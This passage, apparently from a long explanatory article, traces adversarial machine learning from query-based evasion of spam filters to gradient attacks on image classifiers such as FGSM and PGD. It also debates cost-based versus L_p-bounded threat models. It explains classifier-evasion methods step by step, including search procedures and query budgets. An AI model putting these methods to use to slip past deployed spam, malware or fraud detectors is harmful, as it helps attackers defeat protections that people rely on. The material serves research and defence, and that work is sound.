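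The guarantee is surprising because a simpler-looking question about the same classifiers is intractable. Lowd and Meek prove that determining whether a given yes-or-no feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete, even for someone who knows all the weights. For example, a filter might have a threshold of 12, three words that add 3, 5 and 9 to the score, and a fourth that adds 0.5. The fourth word matters because 3 + 9 is exactly 12, and the extra 0.5 pushes the score over the threshold. With a threshold of 11 it would never matter, since no combination of the other words adds up to 11. Checking this means solving the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a target and is as intractable as the knapsack problem.

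The search avoids the problem because the attacker only has to find one low-cost message that passes. The attacker can do this without learning which words matter or how most of the filter works.

The guarantee depends on every change having the same price. In the payment example, an attacker trying to make the fewest changes would swap the $22 email and card for the $50 device. The attacker could refuse swaps that raise the price, but the proof relies on counting changes, so it doesn't apply when prices are unequal.

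### An attack on filters trained on Hotmail

Lowd and Meek tested the method on two spam filters trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which also adds up word weights but chooses them to separate the two classes as well as possible. Both had about 290,000 yes-or-no features. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a companion paper on the same data, describes these features as words and other tokens from the subject and body, plus header properties, that occurred at least ten times in training.

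The simulated spammer didn't know the full list of features. In one setting the spammer could add or disguise any of 23,000 dictionary words, and in the others only the 1,000 most common words or 1,000 random ones. Each changed word added 1 to the cost. To save queries, the attack remembered failed edits that could never succeed later. When looking for a swap, it also grouped the changes into pairs and tried only those pairs instead of every possible pair, since at least one of them must be no better than average.

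The table gives results for 1,000 runs in each setting.

| Word list and filter | Median cost in words | Highest cost | Median cost relative to MAC | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, naive Bayes | 23 | 723 | 1.136 | 261,000 |
| Dictionary, maximum entropy | 10 | 49 | 1.167 | 119,000 |
| Common words, naive Bayes | 34 | 761 | 1.105 | 25,000 |
| Common words, maximum entropy | 12 | 72 | 1.108 | 10,000 |
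| Random words, naive Bayes | 31 | 759 | 1.120 | 23,000 |
| Random words, maximum entropy | 12 | 64 | 1.158 | 9,000 |

The median cost was within 17% of the optimum in every setting, and no run ended more than 50% above it, although the proof allows up to 100%. The few very high costs arose mostly because those spam messages were hard to disguise, rather than because the search performed poorly. In the run that needed 723 words, even the optimal disguise must have needed at least 482.

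Lowd and Meek had the filters' weights, so they could calculate the minimal adversarial cost (MAC) for comparison. When every change costs the same, this calculation doesn't require solving the knapsack problem from the 2004 model, because picking the most helpful changes first gives the exact MAC.

The medians exclude runs in which the attack failed to start. In 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs, the attacker never found a first pair of messages that differed in one feature and got different labels. The attacker could swap only words in the message body during this step, and in these runs other features apparently decided the label. Lowd and Meek expected a real spammer to get around this by editing the subject line or starting from another pair of emails, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

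The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, missing 31% less spam, but it was also easier to evade. The companion paper attributes this vulnerability to the filter's larger weights. Adding the single most effective word gave a typical blocked spam 63% of what it needed to get past the maximum entropy filter, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek retrained the maximum entropy filter to have smaller weights, attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes.

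The companion paper also shows roughly how much queries help a spammer. The spammer builds a list of good words that can be added to any message, and the paper counts how many words it takes to get half of the blocked spam past the filter. Without queries, a spammer guessing from public collections of text needed 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. About 3,100 queries reduced the naive Bayes list to 59 words, and about 4,300 reduced the maximum entropy list to 20. With 62,000 and 69,000 queries, respectively, the lists shrank to 29 and 9 words. Whether a shorter list justifies the queries depends on how many messages it will serve, and later attacks assign an explicit penalty to each query.

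### Finding the price without finding the boundary

Lowd and Meek's method for continuous features measures the weight of every feature, which for a linear classifier means reconstructing the boundary. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) showed that an attacker can find a near-optimal evasion without reconstructing the boundary, both for linear classifiers and for many with curved boundaries.

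These results cover classifiers for which the set of inputs that pass, the set that gets flagged, or both are convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a ball but not in a ring. A linear classifier makes both sets convex. A detector that passes everything within a certain distance of normal behaviour and flags the rest makes only the passing set convex.

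The attacker needs only one input that passes at close to the lowest cost. Finding it doesn't require reconstructing the classifier's boundary, which in general takes a number of queries exponential in the number of features, even if the boundary is convex. Many classifiers may be consistent with the answers to the queries so far, and if one input is a good evasion against all of them, the attacker doesn't have to find out which is the real one. Nelson and colleagues therefore call this problem near-optimal evasion rather than reverse engineering.

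Suppose the flagged side is convex and the attacker has linear costs and a budget of C. With two features, the inputs within budget form a diamond around the original. At each corner, the attacker has used the whole budget to move one feature up or down, so D features give 2D corners.

Every point in the diamond is a weighted average of its corners. If the classifier flags all the corners and the flagged side is convex, it flags the whole diamond, so no evasion exists within the budget. If one corner passes, the attacker has an evasion that costs C. The attacker therefore needs at most 2D queries to learn whether a budget of C is enough.

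The multi-line search repeats this test for different budgets. Suppose the attacker knows that the MAC lies between $1 and $256. The first test is at $16, the geometric mean of the two. If the classifier flags every corner, the MAC is above $16, and the next test is at $64. If a corner passes there, the MAC lies between $16 and $64, and the next test is at $32. The ratio between the upper and lower limits shrinks from 256 to 16, then 4, then 2, and the search stops when it is at most 1 + ε. The number of rounds is

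L = ⌈ log₂ ( log₂(C⁻/C⁺) / log₂(1 + ε) ) ⌉

where C⁻ and C⁺ are the initial upper and lower limits. To get within 10% of the MAC in this example takes six rounds. With 1,000 features, that is at most 12,000 queries.

Two rules reduce the number of queries in practice. The attacker ends a round as soon as one corner passes, because a single success lowers the upper limit. The attacker can also drop the direction of any corner that the classifier has flagged at that cost. The original input is flagged too, so by convexity every point between it and that corner is flagged, and no lower-cost evasion lies in that direction.

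The basic search needs on the order of L·D queries, about the same as Lowd and Meek's method for linear classifiers. Nelson and colleagues also give a version that needs on the order of L + √L·D. It picks one direction, halves the range along it about √L times, then tests the other directions at the resulting lower limit. If the classifier flags them all, one round of tests has shrunk the range a great deal. If one passes, the attacker can drop at least the first direction or another that has proved too expensive. Nelson and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee success with fewer than D or L queries, whichever is larger, so little improvement is possible.

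The improvement matters mainly when the attacker wants high precision. In the example, 1,000 features and an error of 2% require nine rounds, and the more elaborate search lowers the guaranteed maximum from 18,000 queries to about 14,000. At an error of 10%, its guarantee is no better than that of the simple search.

If only the passing side is convex, testing the corners is not enough, because the diamond may touch the passing side in the middle of an edge while all its corners are flagged. Nelson and colleagues instead adapt a randomised method that takes a random walk through the passing side, estimates its centre from the points visited, and cuts away the part where the cost is too high. Each cut removes about a third of the remaining volume, with high probability. The method needs on the order of D⁵ queries, leaving out logarithmic factors. This is polynomial, and so efficient in theory,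 but for D = 1,000 features it comes to 10¹⁵ queries.

### Why L_1 is the easy case

The corner test depends on the shape of the set of inputs within budget, and that shape depends on p. Nelson and colleagues worked out what happens for the whole family of weighted L_p costs. When the flagged side is convex:

- For p below 1, the set curves inwards between the corners and fits inside the diamond. The same 2D queries are enough.
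- For p above 1, the set bulges out beyond the diamond. An evasion can lie in the bulge even if the classifier flags every corner.

Under the L_2 norm with equal prices, the changes within budget form a ball. If the classifier flags all the corners at a cost of C, the attacker can rule out evasions only up to C/√D, the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the diamond. Under L_∞ the limit is C/D. With 100 features and all corners flagged at $100, the attacker would know only that the cheapest evasion costs more than $10 under L_2, or more than $1 under L_∞.

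Testing more directions would fill in the bulge, but the number required grows exponentially. For L_2, Nelson and colleagues prove that any method needs at least

( (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1) )^((D − 2)/2)

queries in the worst case. To get within twice the MAC, so that ε = 1, this comes to about 1.3 million queries for 100 features and more than 2 trillion for 200. For L_∞, any guarantee better than twice the MAC also takes exponentially many queries.

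These results are about the worst classifier in a very large family. Against a linear classifier, an attacker can measure the weights and then calculate the minimum-cost change under any of these norms. If the passing side is convex, the randomised method works for every p ≥ 1, but not in general for p < 1, where the cost function is not convex. L_1 is the only one of these costs for which they could guarantee a near-optimal evasion at any precision, with polynomially many queries, whichever side is convex.

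The search leaves out any feature that has an infinite cost to change. Features that cost nothing to change are harder to handle, because a zero-cost evasion might lie arbitrarily far away along them, and no search can rule that out. Nelson and colleagues suggest giving these features a small cost and lowering it over repeated searches, which may find a good evasion but isn't guaranteed to.

### Sending the queries

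A spammer can query a filter only by sending actual emails, whereas the theory lets the attacker query any point in feature space. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues point out in *Classifier Evasion* that several emails may have the same features and that some combinations of features match no email at all. The attacker may therefore be unable to send a query that the search requires, so the feasible set restricts the search as well as the final attack.

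Queries can also reveal what the attacker is doing. The multi-line search sends variations of the message the spammer wants to deliver, so the spammer's intentions are easy to infer. Nelson and colleagues set this risk aside because they wanted to know the best possible attack rather than a stealthy one.

All these searches assume that the classifier stays the same. Lowd and Meek's companion paper tested what happens when it is retrained. Adding words from their strongest lists made naive Bayes block 87% less spam and maximum entropy more than 99% less. They then retrained both filters with 5,000 additional messages, in which the spam included words from those lists. Both filters went back to blocking about as much spam as before the attack, with or without the added words. The spammer could not query the retrained filters, so the test shows that an old word list stops working after retraining,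 but not that retraining defeats these attacks in the long run.

Random answers are another possible defence, but Lowd and Meek doubted that they would help much, because an attacker can repeat a test and average the results. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, studied a defender who switches at random between different classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on 10% of inputs and the defender uses each half the time, the attacker's best copy will disagree with the defender's answer 5% of the time. This protection comes entirely from the disagreement between the classifiers, and in their experiments on Enron email it faded as the defender trained on more data, because the two classifiers became more alike.

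Vorobeychik and Li also proved a much broader result about fixed classifiers. If a defender can efficiently learn a type of classifier, an attacker who sees enough of the classifier's decisions can use the same learning method to efficiently learn an almost perfect copy. They present this as an answer, for practical purposes, to the open question of which classifiers are easy to evade.

It answers a slightly different question, because its copy is almost perfect in the sense that it makes few mistakes on typical inputs. The cheapest evasion may be a very untypical input, such as a sales pitch padded with linguistics terms, and a copy that is wrong on only 1% of mail could be wrong about exactly those messages. Lowd and Meek measured success by cost, and assumed no typical distribution of inputs, for this kind of reason. A good copy helps an attacker but doesn't guarantee an evasion close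 to the MAC.

### Costs that were already distances

In *Classifier Evasion*, Nelson and colleagues describe the attacker's cost as typically a distance from the attacker's preferred input, and give the unweighted L_p distance as their example.

*Evasion Attack of Multi-Class Linear Classifiers*, by Xiao, Stibor and Eckert, went a step further towards later work on images. It extended the MAC to classifiers with more than two classes, so that each class an attacker might imitate has its own minimal cost. The definition still includes a cost coefficient for each feature, but the experiments set them all to 1. One experiment disguised for-sale advertisements as posts on other topics. The other used 210 grey-scale photographs of ten women's faces, and the attacker had to make a suspect's face pass for an innocent person's. The "adversarial cost" was the L_1 distance between two images, not an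 estimate of what it would cost to alter a face.

The later move to L_p bounds in image research was less abrupt than it is often described, because the theory of evasion costs already used these distances and commonly assigned every feature the same cost when the real costs were unknown.

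## Why did computer vision replace costs with L_p bounds?

When image researchers took up evasion attacks, they used distance to measure how different two images look, whereas earlier work had used it to represent the attacker's cost. Many attacks were also designed to maximize the classifier's error within a fixed distance, rather than to find the smallest successful change. These two shifts happened separately and for different reasons.

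### A limit that still stood for effort

The limit originated in security research. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their strongest evasion attack fooled one detector of malicious PDF files only 0.025% of the time. They thought the detector resisted the attack because it was nonlinear, meaning that it did more than add up weighted features. Biggio and Roli recall wondering what would happen if someone designed an attack for nonlinear classifiers. They realised that an attacker could use the gradient, the rate at which the classifier's score changes with each feature, to choose which features to alter.

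They and their co-authors published the attack the same year. The attacker of Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, solves

minimise g(x′) subject to d(x′, x) ≤ d_max

where g is the classifier's score and d is a distance. This attacker doesn't stop at the boundary, because a defender could block a bare success by moving the threshold slightly. In the payment example, the $22 evasion passes with a score of −0.5. If the bank began to flag everything above −1, that evasion would fail, while the $50 device, at −1.5, would still pass.

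Biggio and colleagues wrote that the distance should reflect the attacker's effort or the cost of the changes. In their main experiment, it was the number of keywords added to a malicious PDF. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, because removing content tends to corrupt the file. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear classifier. The distance gave every keyword equal weight, but it still counted insertions the attacker had to make.

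The same paper includes a toy example in which the attacker alters an image of a handwritten 3 so that the classifier labels it a 7. The attacker could change the image's 784 pixels by a total of at most 5,000 grey levels. This limit used the same L_1 distance, but there is no obvious way to assign a cost to a change of one grey level.

### The smallest change to an image

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from a question with no attacker in it. They wanted to understand what neural networks learn. These are classifiers that pass an input through many layers of simple calculations. A tiny change to a photograph doesn't normally change what it shows, so a good network should give the same label before and after. To test this, they looked for the smallest change r that would produce a chosen wrong label l:

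minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

Here f returns a label instead of a score, and the second condition keeps all m pixel values between 0 and 1. The problem has the same form as the MAC, with the L_2 distance in place of the cost.

Solving it exactly is hard, so they combined the two aims in one formula,

minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

where the loss is low when the network gives the label l, and c sets how much the size of the change matters. They then searched for a suitable c.

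"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reported a close, misclassified version of every image tested, on every network, and called these images adversarial examples. One network, AlexNet, labeled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, less than 2 of the 255 steps between black and white. Random noise did far less harm. On handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the images hardly readable still left 51% correctly classified.

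According to Biggio and Roli, the group had expected visible changes to the background or the objects themselves. Nobody in this experiment loses anything by making a change or gains from a wrong label, so there was no reason to assign costs or benefits.

### One step inside a fixed limit

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy wanted to train networks on adversarial examples, but the earlier search was too slow to produce them in bulk. Their faster method came from an explanation of why the examples exist. Suppose a linear classifier has n features whose weights have an average size of m. If the attacker moves every feature by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by εmn. With ε = 0.01, m = 0.1 and 1,000 pixels, it rises by 1. With 100,000 pixels it rises by 100, though each pixel still changes by only 0.01.

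They argued that neural networks behave in a nearly linear way too. Their attacker's problem is

maximise J(θ, x + η, y) subject to ‖η‖_∞ ≤ ε

where J is the loss, θ stands for the network's weights and y is the true label. If J is treated as linear near x, the solution takes one step:

η = ε · sign(∇_x J(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient ∇_x J, which measures how the loss responds to each pixel, and takes its sign to keep only the direction, up or down.

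Goodfellow and colleagues justified the L_∞ limit by the precision of digital images. Most images store 256 levels of brightness and discard anything finer, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than one level. But in their experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they used ε = 0.25, or about 64 levels. They defended this larger limit by pointing out that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, so people can still read the altered digits.

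At that setting, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. After adversarial training with FGSM, the same kind of network misclassified 17.9%.

*Feature Squeezing* (2017) still describes FGSM in terms of cost, as a method that assumes equal attack strength in every dimension to control "the cost of attacking". This amounts to setting every w_i to 1 in the weighted formula from the spam era.

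### Better searches for the smallest change

Minimisation continued alongside the fixed limit. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built attacks for the L_0, L_2 and L_∞ norms from the problem

minimise ‖δ‖_p + c·f(x + δ) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^n

with

f(x′) = max( max{Z_i(x′) : i ≠ t} − Z_t(x′), −κ )

Z_i is the network's score for class i, and t is the attacker's target class. With κ = 0, f is positive while another class scores higher than t and reaches zero once t matches the highest other score, so raising t's score further does not lower f. A larger κ makes the attack continue until t leads by κ.

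Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f, and the quality of the results differed by a factor of three between the best and the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers and the one that earlier work had mostly recommended.

"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" introduced new attacks on defensive distillation, a training method that had reportedly cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The new attacks succeeded on every image tested under the L_0, L_2 and L_∞ norms. Adversarial examples still existed, but the defence had kept earlier attacks from finding them.

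Carlini and Wagner took the three norms from earlier papers. They wrote that no distance is a perfect measure of how similar two images look to people, and left the search for a better one to others.

### A fixed set to train against

Adversarial training took its standard form with Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote attack and defence as one problem:

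min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner part finds the change in S with the highest loss L, and the outer part adjusts the network's weights to minimize that loss, averaged over the data (E). For S they chose the L_∞ ball, which contains every change that moves no pixel by more than ε. The formula would also work with other sets, such as all changes within a budget. They called for research on richer notions of similarity.

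The inner problem looked intractable because a neural network's loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues ran their search from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images and reached many different peaks, all about equally high. Based on these experiments, they conjectured, but did not prove, that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8 on the 0–255 brightness scale. The trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, and 45.8% under their own attack with 20 steps. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, a network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack, but accuracy dropped sharply when ε was just above 0.3.

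### One step of projected gradient descent

Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats a small version of the FGSM step and corrects any pixel that goes too far:

x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(∇_x L(θ, x^t, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves a point outside the permitted set to the nearest point inside it. Although the method is called gradient descent, the attacker increases the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.

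The table shows one step of the attack on four invented pixel values, with the CIFAR-10 settings of ε = 8 and α = 2. The attack starts from a random point near the original image, so the pixels have already moved by different amounts.

| Pixel | Original | Before the step | Gradient | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 107 | 0.03 | 109 | 108 |
| 2 | 60 | 55 | −0.40 | 53 | 53 |
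| 3 | 4 | 1 | −0.01 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 200 | 200 | 0.002 | 202 | 202 |

Pixel 1 can be at most 108, so the projection lowers it from 109 to 108. Pixel 3 is within 8 of its original value but below the minimum of 0, so it is raised to 0. Pixels 2 and 4 need no correction. Both move by 2, even though the gradient for pixel 2 is 200 times as large, because the step uses only the gradient's sign.

### Was the cost formulation abandoned?

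The objectives fall into a grid:

| | Priced changes | Unweighted distance |
|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest | Dalvi and colleagues; Lowd and Meek | Szegedy and colleagues; Carlini and Wagner |
| Stay within a limit | Kireev and colleagues | Goodfellow and colleagues; Mądry and colleagues |

The attack by Biggio and colleagues belongs in the bottom row, between the columns. They described the distance as the attacker's effort but weighted every unit of change equally.

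Kireev and colleagues write that, after the discovery of adversarial examples in computer vision, the minimal-cost formulation "was largely abandoned" in favour of L_p and other mathematical distances. The four image papers fit this description. None of them assigns a cost to a change, and none needed to, because they studied networks rather than a particular attacker.

This explanation is less accurate about the move from minimum-norm attacks to fixed limits, because researchers never stopped looking for the smallest change. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attacks in 2025 and found that four consistently did best: σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD. The first three are minimum-norm attacks, while APGD, a descendant of PGD, works within a fixed limit. The ranking may slightly favor minimum-norm attacks, because attacks score higher if they find small changes across the whole range of limits.

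Other evidence suggests the opposite. AutoAttack, the usual test for new defences, combines four attacks, one of which, FAB, is a minimum-norm attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB from its tests on the grounds that it is much less effective than the others. Minimum-norm attacks are therefore used mainly as one way to evaluate classifiers, while the standard method of training them relies on a fixed limit on perturbation size.

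### How good were the reasons?

As Kireev and colleagues point out, every number in an image records the colour of a pixel, whereas one column of a bank's data may hold a salary and the next a marital status. This makes equal weights a reasonable default for images, but two changes measured in the same unit can still differ in how visible they are and how easy they are to make. If an attacker can put a sticker on an object but can't touch the wall behind it, changing the background pixels has infinite cost. Biggio and Roli describe how image attacks handle this by restricting those pixels to their original values, which reintroduces a crude form of per-pixel cost.

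Keeping the distance small also keeps the true label the same. Spam researchers never needed this guarantee, because an advertisement is still spam after the spammer rewrites it; the sender's purpose hasn't changed. But if someone replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog and the network classifies it as a dog, the classification is correct. Image researchers needed a rule to exclude such cases, and a distance limit works very well for brightness changes of a level or two.

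The assumption that changes within the limit preserve an image's label becomes less reliable as the limit grows. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label correctly. Yet one earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at a limit of 0.7, but it had tested only with FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged this assumption when they described adversarial training as using a "heuristic labeler" that copies labels from nearby points. The limit also excludes large changes that preserve the label, though real attackers may prefer them.

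Computer vision also adopted L_p bounds for convenience. *Security Matters* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018) argues that L_p norms are more practical in an optimisation problem than Lowd and Meek's more general cost function because they are simple to calculate. To project onto an L_∞ ball, the attacker only has to cut each pixel off at its limit. For an L_2 ball, the attacker shrinks the whole change in proportion, so a change of length 10 under a limit of 5 is halved. This saves considerable computation in training. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an attack with seven steps per image needs 350,000 gradient calculations, each followed by a projection, for each pass through the data.

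But projection is also easy to compute with unequal weights. Under a weighted L_∞ limit, pixel i may change by at most ε/w_i, and the attacker clips any larger change to that limit. If pixel 1 in the table had a weight of 2, its highest permitted value would be 104 instead of 108. Changes that can't be made by degrees, such as a new device in the payment example, are harder to handle because a gradient step might add half a device. For such cases, Biggio and colleagues had suggested moving to whichever permitted neighbour best matches the gradient. Convenience therefore better explains why researchers avoided complicated cost functions than why they dropped costs altogether.

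The strongest practical argument for L_p bounds is that a fixed radius gives everyone the same test. Li and colleagues add that the L_∞ distance doesn't depend on image resolution. If every pixel changes by one level, the L_2 distance doubles when the image has four times as many pixels, while the L_∞ distance stays at one. Researchers can also agree on a radius of 8/255 without agreeing on attackers' costs, which would be much harder.

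A shared radius doesn't guarantee comparable results, though. Rankings can change with the radius, as Risse and colleagues found, and they also depend on the software. Cinà and colleagues scored attacks on a scale where 100% means matching the best known attacks at every radius. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% when run from one library and 26% from another.

A fixed set of allowed changes also makes it possible to certify a classifier, by proving that no change in the set alters its label. Carlini and Wagner point out that such proofs give a lower bound on robustness, while attacks can give only an upper bound. The 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured is an upper bound, since a better attack could lower it. A cost budget also defines a set, so certification is a reason to limit changes but not a reason to measure them with an L_p norm.

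### A field that misdated its beginning

Biggio and Roli complain that a growing number of papers implicitly date adversarial machine learning from 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues presented their work at a conference. The first spam model had appeared ten years earlier. Biggio and Roli argue that newcomers after 2014 rediscovered what security researchers already knew. Their examples include attacks on a substitute copy of the classifier and attacks that project gradient steps back into a permitted region, both of which appear in the 2013 PDF paper. They also think adversarial training resembles the adversary-aware spam filter of 2004.

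Biggio and Roli wrote some of the overlooked work, so they have a stake in this history, but the record supports them. An early version of the paper by Mądry and colleagues traces its min-max problem to the statistician Abraham Wald in 1939, yet cites neither the spam papers nor the PDF attack. The image papers did make new discoveries, above all that invisible changes could defeat the best networks of the time. Still, a researcher who started reading in 2014 could easily have missed the idea that an attack has a cost.

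They also object to the belief that adversarial examples should change the input as little as possible. They think this belief arose because adversarial examples were first used to measure how sensitive networks are. To test security, they would assume that the attacker uses the whole permitted change to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer, and repeat the test at increasing limits.

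One argument against measuring the smallest change that evades a classifier is that it supports only a statement about the average change needed, with no guarantee for a given limit. This is a fair criticism of papers that report only an average, but not of those that report the full curve.

Their better argument is that attackers rarely know the classifier exactly. An example that barely fools the attacker's copy may fail on the real system, while one with a wide margin is more likely to fool both. Carlini and Wagner's results fit this argument. Their attacks succeeded with κ = 0 when they had full access to the distilled network, but they used high-confidence examples to transfer attacks from an ordinary network to a distilled one.

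If changes had prices, this advice would hold only up to a point. In the payment example, lowering the score from −0.5 to −1.5 costs an extra $28. A fraudster who is unsure of the threshold might pay that as insurance, but it would be a waste for one who knows the threshold. An L_∞ limit puts no price on changes within the allowance, so the attacker can gain the extra confidence for free.

The advice to test at increasing limits is sound either way. Biggio and Roli describe a robot's vision system with a defence that rejected images too different from the training data. The defence worked against small changes to an image. Larger changes made the network's inner layers represent a bottle of laundry detergent just as they would a cup, so the defence could not detect the attack.

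### L_p benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

A fixed radius is still standard for testing image classifiers. *RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on every model, with an L_∞ limit of 8/255 for its main CIFAR-10 ranking. Researchers still test new defences at that limit. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses it and describes AutoAttack as the evaluation that researchers widely consider the most reliable.

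In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed all 186 robust models on the leaderboard. Accuracy here is the average share of images the models classify correctly, first on unaltered images and then under AutoAttack. ImageNet is a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Data and limit | Models | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
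| CIFAR-10, L_∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L_2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100, L_∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, L_∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the L_∞ limit classifies 75.3% of attacked images correctly, compared with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017. The real improvement is probably larger, because AutoAttack is a harder test than the one they used. But the best model still gets a quarter of the images wrong, even though people can barely notice the changes this limit allows. The newest CIFAR-10 entries in Bunzel's data are from 2024.

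Robustness also lowers accuracy when nobody is attacking. The same top model gets 93.6% of unaltered images right, while the best ordinary model gets 99.5%. Part of that gap comes from differences in design. Bunzel compared robust CIFAR-10 models under the L_∞ limit with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, and found that the robust ones were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average. To decide whether to accept that loss, a company would need to know how likely an attack is and what it would cost the attacker, and the leaderboard measures neither.

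## What do L_p bounds leave out about real attackers?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked which attackers the new defences were meant to stop. One of the five researchers, Ian Goodfellow, had helped introduce FGSM and its L_∞ limit. They found that well over fifty recent defence papers used the same rules. The attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data, may change it by at most ε under some L_p norm, and wins if the classifier then gets it wrong. Many of these papers claimed to make systems more secure, but they rarely discussed a real system at any length. Gilmer and colleagues knew of no applied work that had used the rules to secure a real system.

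They did not extend this criticism to the older work on spam and malware, or to people who study small changes to inputs for reasons other than security.

### Five kinds of freedom

They argued that realistic rules have to start from what the attacker is free to submit. They distinguished five cases, listed here from most to least restricted.

| What the attacker may submit | Scenario |
|---|---|
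| Indistinguishable change: a given input, altered so that nobody can tell it from the original | None that they found compelling |
| Content-preserving change: a given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | A pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Non-suspicious input: anything that seems genuine to a person | People banned from a building disguise their faces to fool its cameras while guards look on |
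| Content-constrained input: anything that carries the attacker's payload | A spammer sends any email that contains the advertisement |
| Unconstrained input: anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The pirate's customers want the pirate to succeed, so they will put up with cropping or a recording filmed off a television screen, and either can be a very large change under an L_p norm. The spammer may have no original to stay close to, since an image advertisement composed from scratch has no starting point from which to measure a distance.

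Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service in which the attacker needed a change indistinguishable from the original input, and found no compelling case. Subtlety often helps, since it can delay discovery or make the attack easier to deny. But an attacker who can't manage a subtle change can try a cruder one or start from a different input. An L_p limit therefore treats conspicuous changes as prohibited, when for real attackers they are closer to a disadvantage.

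### Knocking over the stop sign

Defence papers often mentioned an attacker who alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. A subtle alteration takes effort and expertise, and may not work on the car's actual software. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could knock the sign over instead. This requires no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and always prevents the car from seeing a stop sign. Wind also knocks signs over, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

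The classifier's MAC is the wrong measure of safety here. Suppose a better classifier raised the cost of a working alteration from $500 to $5,000. If an attacker can still put a bag over the sign for $1, the intersection is no safer. The comparison is weaker for an attacker who wants the effect to last, because somebody will soon remove the bag.

Other popular examples have similar problems. A driver could alter a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but a clear spray that overexposes the photograph would defeat both the camera and a human reviewer. A fraudster could alter a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount, but a bank teller who looked at the image would see the discrepancy. Traditional forgery might fool both the machine and the teller. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) later agreed that the adversarial examples researchers usually study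 are not a significant concern for deployed systems.

### A distance that ignores arrangement

Even if an attacker had to avoid notice, an L_p norm would be a poor measure of what people notice. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting an image by one pixel, which few people would spot but which is usually a large change under any L_p norm.

If the left half of a 32-by-32-pixel greyscale image is black (0) and the right half is white (1), shifting the image one pixel to the right turns the 32 pixels along the boundary from white to black. The L_0 and L_1 distances are both 32, the L_2 distance is about 5.7, and the L_∞ distance is 1. The usual CIFAR-10 limits are 0.5 for L_2 and 8/255, or about 0.03, for L_∞, so the shift is about 11 times the L_2 limit and 32 times the L_∞ limit.

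If 32 white specks are instead scattered over the black half of the unshifted image, anyone would see them, yet all four distances are exactly the same as for the shift. The norms depend on how much each pixel changes but not on where the changes are, so any ε that allows the shift also allows the specks.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested the MNIST defence of Mądry and colleagues, which had held up well within its L_∞ limit, against changes that were obvious but left the digit readable. When they altered only the background, the network got every image wrong. They then drew a single line across each image at a random position and angle. This attack used no information about the network and needed a median of 6 queries. These results are unsurprising because the defence was never designed for such changes, but someone trying to post a banned picture would still be willing to use them.

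### Changing the object itself

An attacker can directly set the pixels of a digital image, which are the classifier's input. A malware detector may instead record which permissions an app requests and which web addresses it contains, and the attacker has to edit the app's code to change them. An attacker who knows which features would evade the detector may still not know how to write a working program that has them.

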